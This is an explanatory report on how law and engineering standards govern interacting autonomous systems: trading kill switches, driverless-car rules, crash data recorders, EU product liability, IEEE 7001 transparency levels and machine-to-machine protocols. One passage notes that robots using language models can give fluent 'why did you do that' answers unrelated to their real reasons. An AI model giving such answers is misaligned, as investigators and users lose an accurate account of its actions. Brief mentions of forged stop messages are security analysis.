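Financial markets have fewer unplanned encounters between unfamiliar systems, because every order passes through a trading venue with its own rules. The EU's main law on the subject, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018, together with more detailed regulations. Orders from trading programs must carry identifiers that show which algorithm made the investment decision and which one carried it out. The venue keeps these identifiers and regulators can obtain them, but competitors can't see them. This selective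 disclosure limits the risk of collusion, but the identifiers reveal little about an algorithm's plans or reasons.

The EU also requires what it calls "kill functionality". A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all of the venues it connects to. It must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one program without stopping them all. Venues must have a similar power over their members' orders, for example when a member can't cancel them because its own systems have failed. A venue can therefore override a firm's system when the firm has lost control of it, which a city can't do directly with a driverless car.

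Cancelling orders doesn't undo trades that have already gone through, so the rules also try to catch errors earlier. Firms must block orders outside set price limits. They must also limit how many times a strategy can run before the system switches it off and waits for a person to turn it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Knight Capital's failure sent out millions of unintended orders. At its average rate, about 7,400 would have gone out before an alert at the five-second limit.

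In the United States, the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. They must have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over them, so a customer with a fast trading program can't switch them off. The rule doesn't require a broker to explain its programs to other traders.

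Knight was already subject to this rule when its system failed. The SEC could punish the firm afterwards, but the firm hadn't connected its risk monitor to the system that sent orders, despite the rule. A firm's failure to carry out such a duty may go unnoticed until the control is needed, which is a reason for regulators to demand tests of stop controls as well as written procedures.

### The four regimes side by side

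The table gives the main duties, as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | What a company discloses, and to whom | Who can stop what | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's driverless-vehicle rules | Safety case and incident reports to the DMV; roads and hours to local authorities; a cabin light for passengers | Emergency officials can have one car stopped or moved, or a fleet directed out of an area; the DMV can restrict a whole fleet | Emergency duties since 1 July 2026; SB 1246 from 1 July 2028 |
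| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | The fact that it is an AI system, to people who deal with it directly | No stop power | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Instructions to the organisation using the system; technical documents to regulators | That organisation's overseers can stop its system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Planned actions and reasons to operators; live status to a remote supervisor | The supervisor can stop a mobile machine; stop controls also halt related equipment where needed | 20 January 2027 |
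| EU trading rules | Algorithm identifiers to venues and, through them, regulators | A firm can cancel all its unexecuted orders; a venue can cancel a member's | January 2018 |
| US market access rule | Little beyond the broker's own records | The broker's controls block orders before they reach the market | In force before Knight's failure in 2012 |

### Is law too slow and too narrow?

A robotaxi company can update the software in its whole fleet several times while a legislature debates one bill. The dates support the complaint that law is slow. California took about two years to turn its 2024 statute into binding duties for companies, and the law that deals with obstructions like those of December 2025 won't apply until the middle of 2028. The EU passed the Machinery Regulation in 2023 and will start applying it in 2027. It has also postponed the high-risk part of the AI Act.

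The California DMV's rules could also be undone. Covington reports that the state's Teamsters union promised to challenge them in court, and that leading state and federal policymakers promised to overturn or negate them. It adds that federal vehicle law may override some of the design requirements, including the voice link and the cabin light.

The freeway order shows how legislators can reduce the delay. If they give an agency the power to act against any imminent hazard, they don't have to foresee that a car will drive into a construction zone. The DMV only had to decide that this situation was an imminent hazard. But broad terms leave a lot to the agency's judgement, which creates uncertainty for the companies. Covington points out, for example, that the rules never define "unreasonable risk", on which permits depend. The right to a quick hearing makes this uncertainty easier to accept.

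The complaint that law is too narrow is harder to answer. Suppose a delivery robot and a driverless car block each other at the entrance to a hospital car park in a European city, while a software agent keeps sending more deliveries there. Machinery law probably covers the robot and vehicle law covers the car. The only rule for the agent may be that people who deal with it must be told it is an AI system. The company responsible for each system could comply with the rules that apply to it without telling the others anything. Drones are a partial exception, because aviation law requires many of them to broadcast their identity and position.

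A single law for every autonomous system wouldn't necessarily do better. The AI Act comes closest to one, but its provisions on interaction are so general that two companies could read them differently. An engineer can't work out from "as resilient as possible" which message a robot should send when it is about to reverse. Trading rules can be precise because the machines all do similar things through the same few venues. It would probably be more useful to regulate the places where machines from different sectors meet, such as a hospital entrance or a city street, and to give someone authority over all the machines there.

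The strongest argument for law is that companies can't be relied on to protect people they have no contract with. Fire crews and road workers, for example, have no contract with Waymo. California's law lets fire crews demand an answer, and the DMV could protect road workers without their having to ask. A company may offer the same protection voluntarily, but it can withdraw it when money is short. Product liability law also protects people who have no contract with the company, though mainly after they have been hurt.

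That argument is convincing for override, where a stranger may need to stop a machine within minutes and has no other claim on its owner. It is less convincing for disclosure between machines, because these laws require very little of it outside the markets. A legislature could order companies whose vehicles use the same street to share the vehicles' plans, but the order would achieve little until engineers had agreed on a message that all the vehicles could read.

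## How can anyone establish afterwards which system caused the harm?

Most of those legal duties are meant to prevent harm. Once somebody is hurt, the victim and the authorities need to find out which machine was responsible, often with no driver to question. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes that the driving system may provide the only account of a collision.

When systems from two makers are involved, each has its own log, possibly timed by a different clock. Each log belongs to a company that could save money if the other is blamed. Either log may also record what its machine did but not why.

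### Two robots and two clocks

Suppose two delivery robots from different makers, A and B, head towards each other along the middle of a pavement. A swerves, B stops abruptly, and a woman walking close behind B falls over it and breaks her wrist. The robots never touch. Each maker later produces its log.

| Event | Time in the robot's own log | Time on A's clock, if B's clock is two seconds fast |
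|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 14:05:10 (A's log) | 14:05:10 |
| B stops | 14:05:11 (B's log) | 14:05:09 |
| B registers a jolt as the woman falls | 14:05:13 (B's log) | 14:05:11 |

If the clocks agree, A swerved first, probably into the space B was about to use, and B had to stop, so A looks responsible. If B's clock is two seconds fast, the same entries mean that B stopped first and A swerved to avoid it, so B looks responsible.

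To measure the clock error, an investigator needs an event that both robots recorded. If A's camera shows the woman falling at 14:05:11, comparing that with the time of the jolt in B's log gives the two-second difference. A message between the robots would also work. If A logged sending its position at 14:05:02 and B logged receiving it at 14:05:04, B's clock is about two seconds ahead. System-to-system transparency can therefore help an investigator even when it did nothing to prevent the accident. But A didn't hit anything, so its software may have overwritten the footage before anyone asks for it.

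Knowing the order of events still doesn't establish the cause. B may have stopped first because A had just signalled that it was going to swerve, in which case A's message triggered the accident even though A moved second. Or B's software may have misclassified a shadow as a child. The entry "emergency stop" fits both explanations, so an investigator needs to know what B received and detected. IEEE 7001 grades systems partly on how much of this they record for investigators.

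The maker of B is the company most likely to know that B's clock runs fast, perhaps from its maintenance records, but it benefits if nobody else finds out.

### What a driverless car will have to record

Most new cars have an event recorder, but it is of limited use here. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, written for the UK government, explain that conventional recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags, so hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record. The UN rule for these recorders, Regulation No. 160, also excludes the date, time and location of the event from the recorded data. Investigators therefore cannot use clock times to match the data from two recorders.

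On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that they require each vehicle to have a data storage system for automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, this system must record time-stamped events, such as when the automation was on or off, when the car left the conditions it was designed for, and when it fell back to a safe state. It must also keep more detailed data from around a trigger such as a collision, including the car's movements and sensor information. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the drafting group also agreed to make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

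That is a large improvement, and for two robots like A and B the images alone might show the order of events. But time stamps are only as accurate as the clock that produces them. An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping, allows its recorder's time stamps to be wrong by up to one second. The time stamps of two compliant cars could therefore differ by two seconds, the same gap as in the example.

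In 2022 the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that the recorder's main purpose was to monitor safety and show when the automated system was in control, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group* (2022). Establishing liability was a permitted secondary use. Chen and Hynd note that in Great Britain, a record showing that the automation was driving can place legal responsibility on the company behind it rather than on the person in the car. If two driverless cars collide, both records will show that software was driving, but that alone won't establish which software was at fault.

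A car can also cause a crash it isn't involved in, for example by swerving so that two others collide. Unless something triggers its recorder, it may keep only the list of events and no images. The group that wrote the recorder requirements left near misses for a second phase. In March 2026 its members were still discussing what counts as a near miss and how much recording them would improve safety, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the group's notes. Final proposals for amending the UN rules are due by January 2029, according to a work plan on GlobalAutoRegs.

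### How much data is too much?

The companies that would build the recorders want them to store less. *Shaping the standard*, by the European car-parts suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that keeping excessive or non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and create compliance bottlenecks. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), by CLEPA and the carmakers' association OICA, argues more specifically that several of the triggers for lorries and buses are unreliable signs of a crash. Sudden deceleration, for example, is too sensitive a trigger if a vehicle has to store the resulting data for several months.

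The objection to triggers that mostly capture ordinary braking is reasonable, because the useful recordings would be hard to find among the rest. It is weaker for a trigger that detects a sharp swerve close to another vehicle. Fourteen seconds of data is not much to store, and it may be the only evidence from a vehicle that caused a crash and drove on.

SAFE (2026), a US energy and national security group, objects instead that standardised access to the data could allow surveillance and reverse engineering. It wants the rules to require only a minimal set of data. These risks are a reason to restrict access, but an investigator can't recover data that the car never stored.

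### Who may read it, and what makers must report

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes draft rules that require recorded data to be protected against tampering, retrievable through an electronic interface, and in standard formats. The manufacturer must also supply the information needed to interpret the data. The draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, adds that the interface must follow a publicly available standard, so an investigator shouldn't need the manufacturer's proprietary tools to read the recorder.

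It is less clear who has the right to read the recorded data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complained that the draft guidance gave access to "authorized entities" without defining them or setting out what legal process they must follow. A pedestrian injured by a driverless car therefore can't assume that she would have access. Unless the final guidance settles these points, national law will have to.

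Manufacturers also have to report to the authorities without being asked. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) lists collisions, emergency manoeuvres, driving outside the intended conditions, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications among the reportable events. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year.

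Establishing which system caused the harm depends on the manufacturer finding out about the event. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later from federal investigators. Consumer Reports (2026) cites both cases in its comments on the existing US reporting order. It wants any manufacturer that is technically able to receive data from its vehicles to be required to identify and report incidents. Otherwise a company can reduce what it has to report by collecting less data.

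The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, warned that safety analyses, incident reports and recorder data would together give US litigants an extensive body of evidence to demand. It asked that internal safety analyses be protected from use as admissions. There is a case for this, since engineers who expect a lawsuit are likely to write less frankly. But those analyses may be the best available explanation of what caused the harm.

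The UN rules come in two versions and do not yet bind manufacturers everywhere. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which must each decide whether to write it into domestic law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for the EU, Japan and others that approve vehicles before sale. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object to Regulation No. 185. If more than a fifth of them object, it fails. Otherwise, it takes effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

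### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the taxi began to pull over, which is normally a way to reach a safe state. The woman was underneath the car, which dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

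A human driver and Cruise's autonomous car both caused her injuries, and Cruise had recordings of both. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that company leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed their car, rather than the human driver, for the original accident. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October.

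Accounts differ on what officials saw at those meetings. California's DMV said the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned any further movement. Cruise said it had played the full video. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise staff tried to play it, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. The staff had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and did not describe the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, left out the dragging, as did a second report ten days later.

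The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the full video, received it on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly for misrepresenting safety information. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide two days later. It recalled 950 cars to change their software, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine executives.

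In 2024, Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 under an agreement with the US Justice Department, in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Losing its permits almost certainly cost Cruise more, because it had no driverless service to sell. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

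The officials had no independent way to see Cruise's video. If the DMV had been able to download it directly on the morning of 3 October, what Cruise chose to mention would have mattered much less. A better recorder would have made little difference, because Cruise already had the video and a legal duty to report.

### Suing over software in Europe

Regulators can suspend a permit, but an injured person usually wants compensation and has to prove her case to get it. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace one from 1985. Under both directives, a person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without showing that the manufacturer was careless. She must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

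The new directive states that software is a product, which the old one left unclear. The developer of a delivery robot's navigation program can therefore be liable, as well as the company that built the robot. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must also consider how other products "that can be expected to be used together with" it could foreseeably affect it, including through a connection between them.

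If a claimant presents enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form.

Three presumptions then make her case easier to prove, though the manufacturer can rebut each of them.

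| What the court presumes | When it does so |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence; or the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage |
| The defect caused the damage | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect |
| Either of these, or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely |

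The directive takes effect through national laws. Germany's justice ministry, for example, published a draft of a new Product Liability Act in September 2025. If a country is late in passing its law, an injured person there can't invoke the directive itself against a private company, although the courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules will still apply to robots already on the streets.

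### The two robots in court

The woman with the broken wrist could sue both makers. Medical records and a witness should make her claim plausible, and the court could then order the makers to produce both logs, A's footage and the maintenance records for B's clock. If B's maker refused, the court would presume that B was defective. A fall is a typical result of a robot stopping suddenly in front of someone, so the court would probably also presume that the defect caused her injury.

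But if A's software has overwritten its footage, there is nothing to disclose. The directive places no general duty on makers to keep records, though a missing recorder can count against a maker if another law required one. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, robots whose behaviour can evolve will have to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But the regulation says the data is "exclusively" for showing an authority that the machine complies. A's maker could argue that this prevents the woman from using the data in her claim, and it isn't obvious how a court would rule.

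If the logs survive but nobody can reconcile their timestamps, the woman could rely on the presumption for complex cases, but she would still have to show that a particular robot was likely to be defective. Each maker could reply that the other robot is just as likely to be the cause. The directive doesn't define "likely", so national courts will have to decide whether an even chance is enough.

Another possibility is that each robot did what a reasonable designer would want and only the combination was dangerous, as with the booksellers' pricing programs. The provision on other products may not help the woman, because rival robots that happen to meet on a pavement are arguably not "used together". Her better argument is probably that anyone is entitled to expect a pavement robot to cope with other pavement robots.

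If the court finds both makers liable, the injured person can recover the whole sum from either one. The maker that pays can then claim a share from the other, and national law sets the size of that share. The directive's disclosure orders and presumptions are for injured people, so they don't appear to help one maker prove its case against another. The makers would have to rely on the same two logs and on whatever procedure the national court has for obtaining evidence.

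The directive doesn't cover damage to the robots themselves, because it excludes property used only for business. The delivery firms that run the robots are liable under it only if they also count as manufacturers, for example because they substantially modified a robot. Otherwise, the woman would have to sue them under national negligence law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

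These rules also give makers a mixed incentive to keep records. A maker that keeps a detailed log has to produce it, even if the log shows that its robot was at fault. If it keeps hardly any records, it has little to produce and may face no presumption for their absence, unless another law required them.

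## What do engineering standards specify, and what do they leave out?

A law can require a company to keep a log or to stop its machine on request, but engineers still have to decide what the log records, what the stop command looks like and which messages the machine sends to other machines. They mostly settle these questions in technical standards, which are fairly well developed for single machines but patchier for machines that interact.

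### Transparency on a scale of 0 to 5

IEEE 7001 is the main attempt to make transparency something an engineer can test. It defines a scale for each of five audiences (users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses), from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most that is achievable. Each level sets a requirement that the system must demonstrably meet. A tester checks whether the required manual, function or log is there, rather than judging whether a robot is fairly or very transparent.

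Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of the 2021 draft's levels, as they apply to robots, for two of the audiences.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, users' commands and the robot's movements |
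| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log, in line with an existing open or industry standard, plus high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The levels for investigators build on one another, so a robot at level 4 also meets level 3. The levels for users are independent, so a designer may offer the simulation instead of the manual.

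The working group set level 1 at what well-designed robots already had, and deliberately made the higher levels demanding. In 2021, a robot that could answer "why did you just do that?" was beyond the state of the art. Language models have since made it much easier to build one that answers fluently, but its answers can be plausible and have little to do with the real cause. A robot that gives such answers ought to fail level 3 for users, because the standard's definition of transparency requires honesty. But a tester who only checks that the function exists would pass it. To catch the problem, the tester would have to compare the robot's answers with a log of its actual reasons, which investigators get only at level 4.

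### A teddy bear and a hospital cleaner

Engineers can use the levels to assess an existing system or specify a new one. Winfield and colleagues illustrate both uses with hypothetical products.

The assessment covers RoboTED, an internet-connected teddy bear with a chatbot and cameras for eyes. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, because parents get a manual and families get an online visual guide. It reaches level 1 for the public, because it announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for each expert audience, but for accident investigators this depends on a log that was added late, after a review of the toy's ethical risks found that it kept none and recommended adding one.

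The specification is for a new robot vacuum cleaner that nextVac, which makes them for homes, wants to sell to hospitals and care homes. Its staff visit such places and talk to cleaners and managers. Before they design anything, they choose a level for each audience and write down why.

| Audience | Highest level chosen | What nextVac will provide | Why it stops there, where the company says |
|---|---|---|---|
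| Users | 2 | A manual, and an interactive guide for operators and facilities managers | The robot has few behaviours, and lights and sounds will signal them |
| Public | 2 | An obviously mechanical appearance, signals of what the robot is doing, visible cues to where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores | – |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of the system and how the company validated it, and a simulation of the robot | – |
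| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions but no personal data | The robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and complete audit trails for all three | – |

The last column may be the most useful part of the exercise, because the company has to explain why it left something out, and a hospital or regulator can then challenge its reasons.

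The explanation for requiring only a level 3 log is open to challenge once the robot shares a corridor with other machines. If the cleaner stops suddenly and another firm's delivery robot swerves round it into a patient's trolley, a level 3 log would show that the cleaner decided to stop, but not whether the cause was a patient's foot, a reflection on the wet floor or the delivery robot. Even if a machine has only a few behaviours, each can have many causes, so level 4 would be worth having.

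Even level 3 might be hard to reach, because it requires a log that follows an existing open or industry standard. Winfield and colleagues noted in 2021 that no such standard yet existed for robots in general.

### How little it takes to comply

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. Nearly every robot could comply because it comes with a user manual. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that simply calling a system "compliant" would be misleading. The proper claim lists the level reached for each audience, and a hospital buying robots should ask for that list. The hospital would still have to decide which levels are high enough, and Winfield and colleagues recommend basing that choice on an assessment of the ethical risks.

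IEEE also runs a voluntary certification programme, CertifAIEd, which covers transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. A certificate could reduce the checking a buyer has to do.

The standard also doesn't tell designers how to build any of these features. The draft requires an event recorder for investigators but describes its functions only in very general terms. Two manufacturers could therefore both comply and still produce logs that an investigator can't easily combine. The working group intended IEEE 7001 as an umbrella standard, with other committees writing more precise versions for vehicles, healthcare and other fields. IEEE (2022) lists no active projects for the group, so any such versions will probably come from another group.

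The IEEE standard deliberately excludes the transparency of one system to another, which is its most serious gap for autonomous systems that interact. It does cover how the parts of a single system interact, so coverage may depend largely on where a maker draws the system's boundary. Twenty cleaning robots sold to a hospital with one control program could arguably count as one system, and the standard would then cover their interactions. If the hospital adds a second firm's delivery robots, the messages between the two firms' machines fall outside the standard.

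### One motorway merge, four kinds of message

The SAE taxonomy J3216 gives road engineers terms for what IEEE leaves out. It sorts cooperation between vehicles into four classes, A to D, which FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2025) describes as involving increasing cooperation.

Suppose an automated van on a slip road is 200 metres from the point where it has to join the motorway, travelling at 25 metres a second. An automated car in the nearest lane is 240 metres from the same point, at 30 metres a second. They will get there together:

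200/25 = 240/30 = 8 seconds.

If the car slows to an average of 24 metres a second, it will take 240/24 = 10 seconds and arrive two seconds behind the van.

| Class | What the vehicles send | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|
| A: sharing status | Each sends its position and speed | Can work out that they will arrive together; needn't respond |
| B: sharing intent | The van sends its plan to keep its speed and join in eight seconds | The car can slow down, but doesn't have to |
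| C: seeking agreement | The van proposes that the car slow down and let it in | The car accepts or rejects the plan, or proposes another |
| D: prescribing action | Roadside equipment directs the car to slow down and the van to go first | Both do as directed, if their makers designed them to accept such directions in this situation |

With class A alone, both vehicles might brake, or both might speed up, and still arrive at the same time. Class B avoids this if only one of them changes its plan in response. Class C lets them agree on a plan, but FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) says that both need the authority to do so. A vehicle may also abandon an agreed plan if circumstances change, so the van still needs enough room to stop.

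Class D comes closest to override, because a road authority could use it to redirect vehicles from several makers at once. It might have helped when a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. California lets officials order a fleet out of an area but doesn't require a common signal, and a class D message could supply one. But a wrong or forged message would also redirect every vehicle that accepted it.

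This work is at an early stage. SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge directed by roadside equipment and includes a test procedure suited to simulations and test tracks. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tested cooperative merging with up to five vehicles on a closed track, using simulated traffic data. *A Simple Analytical Model for Predicting Cooperative Ratio* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to class C.

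SAE classifies J3216 as only an information report. The report defines terms but doesn't prescribe a communication protocol, so two cars whose makers both advertise class C cooperation may have no message type in common.

### Warehouse robots under one control system

Standards are more developed for warehouses, probably because one company usually controls the whole building. The most detailed interface is VDA 5050. Germany's associations of carmakers and machine builders wrote it so that one control program can run robots from several makers. The current version, 3.0, is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026).

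Under this standard, each robot reports to a central program called fleet control, which assigns jobs and manages traffic. The robots send nothing directly to one another. A robot's report includes its maker and serial number, its current job, load and battery charge, any errors, whether it is driving or paused, and, if it can work them out, its position and speed. Robots that choose their own routes must also send two versions of their plan, one covering the longer route and one giving estimated arrival times at nearby points. According to VDA (2026), this lets the robots plan the details while fleet control still influences where they go.

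This arrangement can handle a narrow aisle where two robots can't pass. The site marks the aisle as a zone that needs permission. A robot must request entry, and fleet control grants, queues or rejects the request. Fleet control can also set an expiry time for the permission or withdraw it later. A robot that loses permission while inside stops, carries on or drives out, depending on the site's setting for that zone. By default, it stops and reports an error. The setting matters because stopping in an aisle that leads to a fire exit may be safe for the robot but not for the building.

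The central program can also give orders that take effect immediately. Every robot must support the orders to pause, resume and cancel. When paused, the robot ends automatic driving at once, even between waypoints, and keeps its job for later. When a job is cancelled, the robot drops it but may first drive on to the next waypoint.

An operator can therefore halt a mixed fleet by having the central program pause every robot, whoever made it. But this isn't reliable enough for an emergency, because the robots receive orders over a wireless network on what the specification calls a "best effort" basis, so an order may get lost. A robot that loses its connection keeps driving until it reaches the last waypoint that fleet control released to it. Each robot reports whether it has paused, so the operator can see where an order failed, provided that the reports still arrive.

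VDA 5050 doesn't provide an emergency stop; it only lets robots report whether someone has triggered one, on the machine or for the whole site. VDA says nobody should treat the document as a safety standard, and KIT, the Karlsruhe institute that leads its development, adds in *What is the VDA 5050?* that robots must meet local safety standards. A site needs a separate emergency stop, and in a mixed fleet someone has to ensure it reaches every make of robot.

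The specification is clearer about whose orders take priority than the aviation rules were before Überlingen. When a worker switches a robot to manual, the robot drops its job, and fleet control must not send it further orders. In another mode, the worker steers while the robot keeps its job, and the only immediate order fleet control may send is a cancellation. In both modes, the worker beside the robot outranks fleet control, and the robot reports which mode it is in.

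Central reporting could also help investigators when two robots' clocks disagree. Every report carries a time stamp from the robot, and fleet control can record when the report arrives. If one robot's clock runs two seconds fast, its reports will have time stamps later than their recorded arrival times.

VDA 5050 does not define messages between control programs, such as those of two logistics firms that share a building and each run their own fleet. It also does not specify how to choose which robot goes first or how to clear a deadlock, although it assigns both tasks to fleet control.

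An American alternative, MassRobotics' *AMR Interop Standard*, lets robots share information without sharing a controller. MassRobotics, a robotics centre in Boston, first published it in May 2021. The standard covers each robot's location, speed, direction, health and availability, and lets people supply similar information about themselves through mobile devices. Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots* describes one message for setup and another for status, which includes where the robot is going next. Makers don't have to share their proprietary maps, according to Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics, Partners Demonstrate Interoperability Standard at AMR and Logistics Week*, which probably makes it easier for competitors to join. Both messages only report information, so a site that wants a common way to stop all its robots has to get it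 from somewhere else.

### Agents that introduce themselves

A software agent mainly needs to report to other agents what it can do and who runs it, since it has no position or speed to report. Google published a protocol for this, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025 and soon handed it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects.

An agent that supports A2A publishes an "agent card", a file that gives the agent's name, provider and web address, the tasks it can do, and how others must prove their identity to use it. A shop's agent could read the card of a courier's agent, send that agent a delivery request, and then receive updates showing whether the task is in progress, waiting for more information, finished or failed.

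The protocol is designed to let agents work together without revealing their memory, reasoning or tools. This protects trade secrets, and companies might not connect their agents otherwise. But when a delivery fails, the shop's agent may not find out why unless the courier's agent provides the reason.

The shop's agent can also ask the courier's agent to cancel a task, but the courier's agent may reply that it can't, which is reasonable if the van has already left. The request covers only that task and doesn't let the shop stop the courier's agent altogether. If the courier's agent has passed part of the work to a third agent, the protocol doesn't guarantee that the third agent will receive the cancellation.

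An agent on an ordinary website can look like a person using a browser, which is part of the court dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, have been working on a remedy called Web Bot Auth. The company that runs an agent signs each of its requests with a secret cryptographic key and publishes a matching public key, which the website uses to check the signature. A valid signature shows which company's key signed the request, but not what the agent plans to do on the site.

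The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. It began by consulting on, among other things, how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, so a finished document would bind them only if a law or contract required them to follow it.

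### Reasons, and whether they are true

Most of these standards cover identity, state or plans. They cover reasons less well and rarely provide a way to check that a message is true.

| Standard | Where reasons come in | What it does about false messages |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Answers to users' questions at level 3; logged reasons for investigators at level 4 | Requires honesty by definition, but the tests mostly look for features |
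| SAE J3216 | Class C messages may include considerations behind a proposed plan | Defines no check |
| VDA 5050 | Error reports may give possible causes | A robot must report when it has lost its position; nothing tests the reports it sends |
| MassRobotics | None in the information it lists | No check among its listed features |
| A2A | Only if an agent adds them | Companies can sign agent cards, which protects against forgery |
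| Web Bot Auth | None | Verifies the signature on a request, but not the content |

Cryptographic signatures prove where a message came from, but not that it is accurate. A car with a faulty sensor will send the wrong position with a valid signature. VDA 5050 leaves cybersecurity to whoever sets up the network, and VDA warns that a robot can't verify who sent an immediate order. On a badly protected network, an intruder might be able to pause every robot in a warehouse, or restart robots that someone had paused for a good reason.

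One way to check the accuracy of a machine's reports is to compare them with what other machines detect. Class A messages can include what a vehicle's sensors detect as well as its position. If the car on the motorway reports that it is 240 metres from the merge but the van's sensors put it at 200, at least one of those figures is wrong. The taxonomy permits this comparison but doesn't require it.

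The lack of reasons matters less when one controller runs all the robots. When a VDA 5050 robot asks to enter an aisle, its request has no field for how urgent the job is or why it needs that route. Fleet control doesn't need one, because it assigned the job. When rival firms' robots meet at a doorway, no single system has that information for both. An urgency field would help only if the firms used it honestly, but each would gain by marking all its parcels urgent. The firms would need a way to audit those claims, or a rule that ignores urgency, such as first come, first served.

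People who approve or investigate machines also need to know why a machine acted as it did. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it has calculated that this is the best way to avoid an accident. Both would send the same position, speed and planned path. Without the reason, an investigator couldn't tell whether to correct the car's data or consider when a machine may break a rule.

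### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

These standards are not binding merely because a committee published them. Fisher and colleagues describe how they can come to matter through certification, which checks whether a system follows the rules set by regulations. Certifiers look to standards for guidance on how to prove that it does. But Fisher and colleagues also point out that regulators never use many existing standards, and that most standards contain little or nothing about autonomy.

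In the EU, the strongest link between a standard and the law is the presumption of conformity. A law sets a broad requirement, and the European Commission asks one of three European standards bodies to write a detailed standard for meeting it. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Robots, standards and the law* (Fosch Villaronga and Golia, 2019) gives the 2006 Machinery Directive as an example and notes that ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, entered European law this way. The new Machinery Regulation and the AI Act use the same mechanism.

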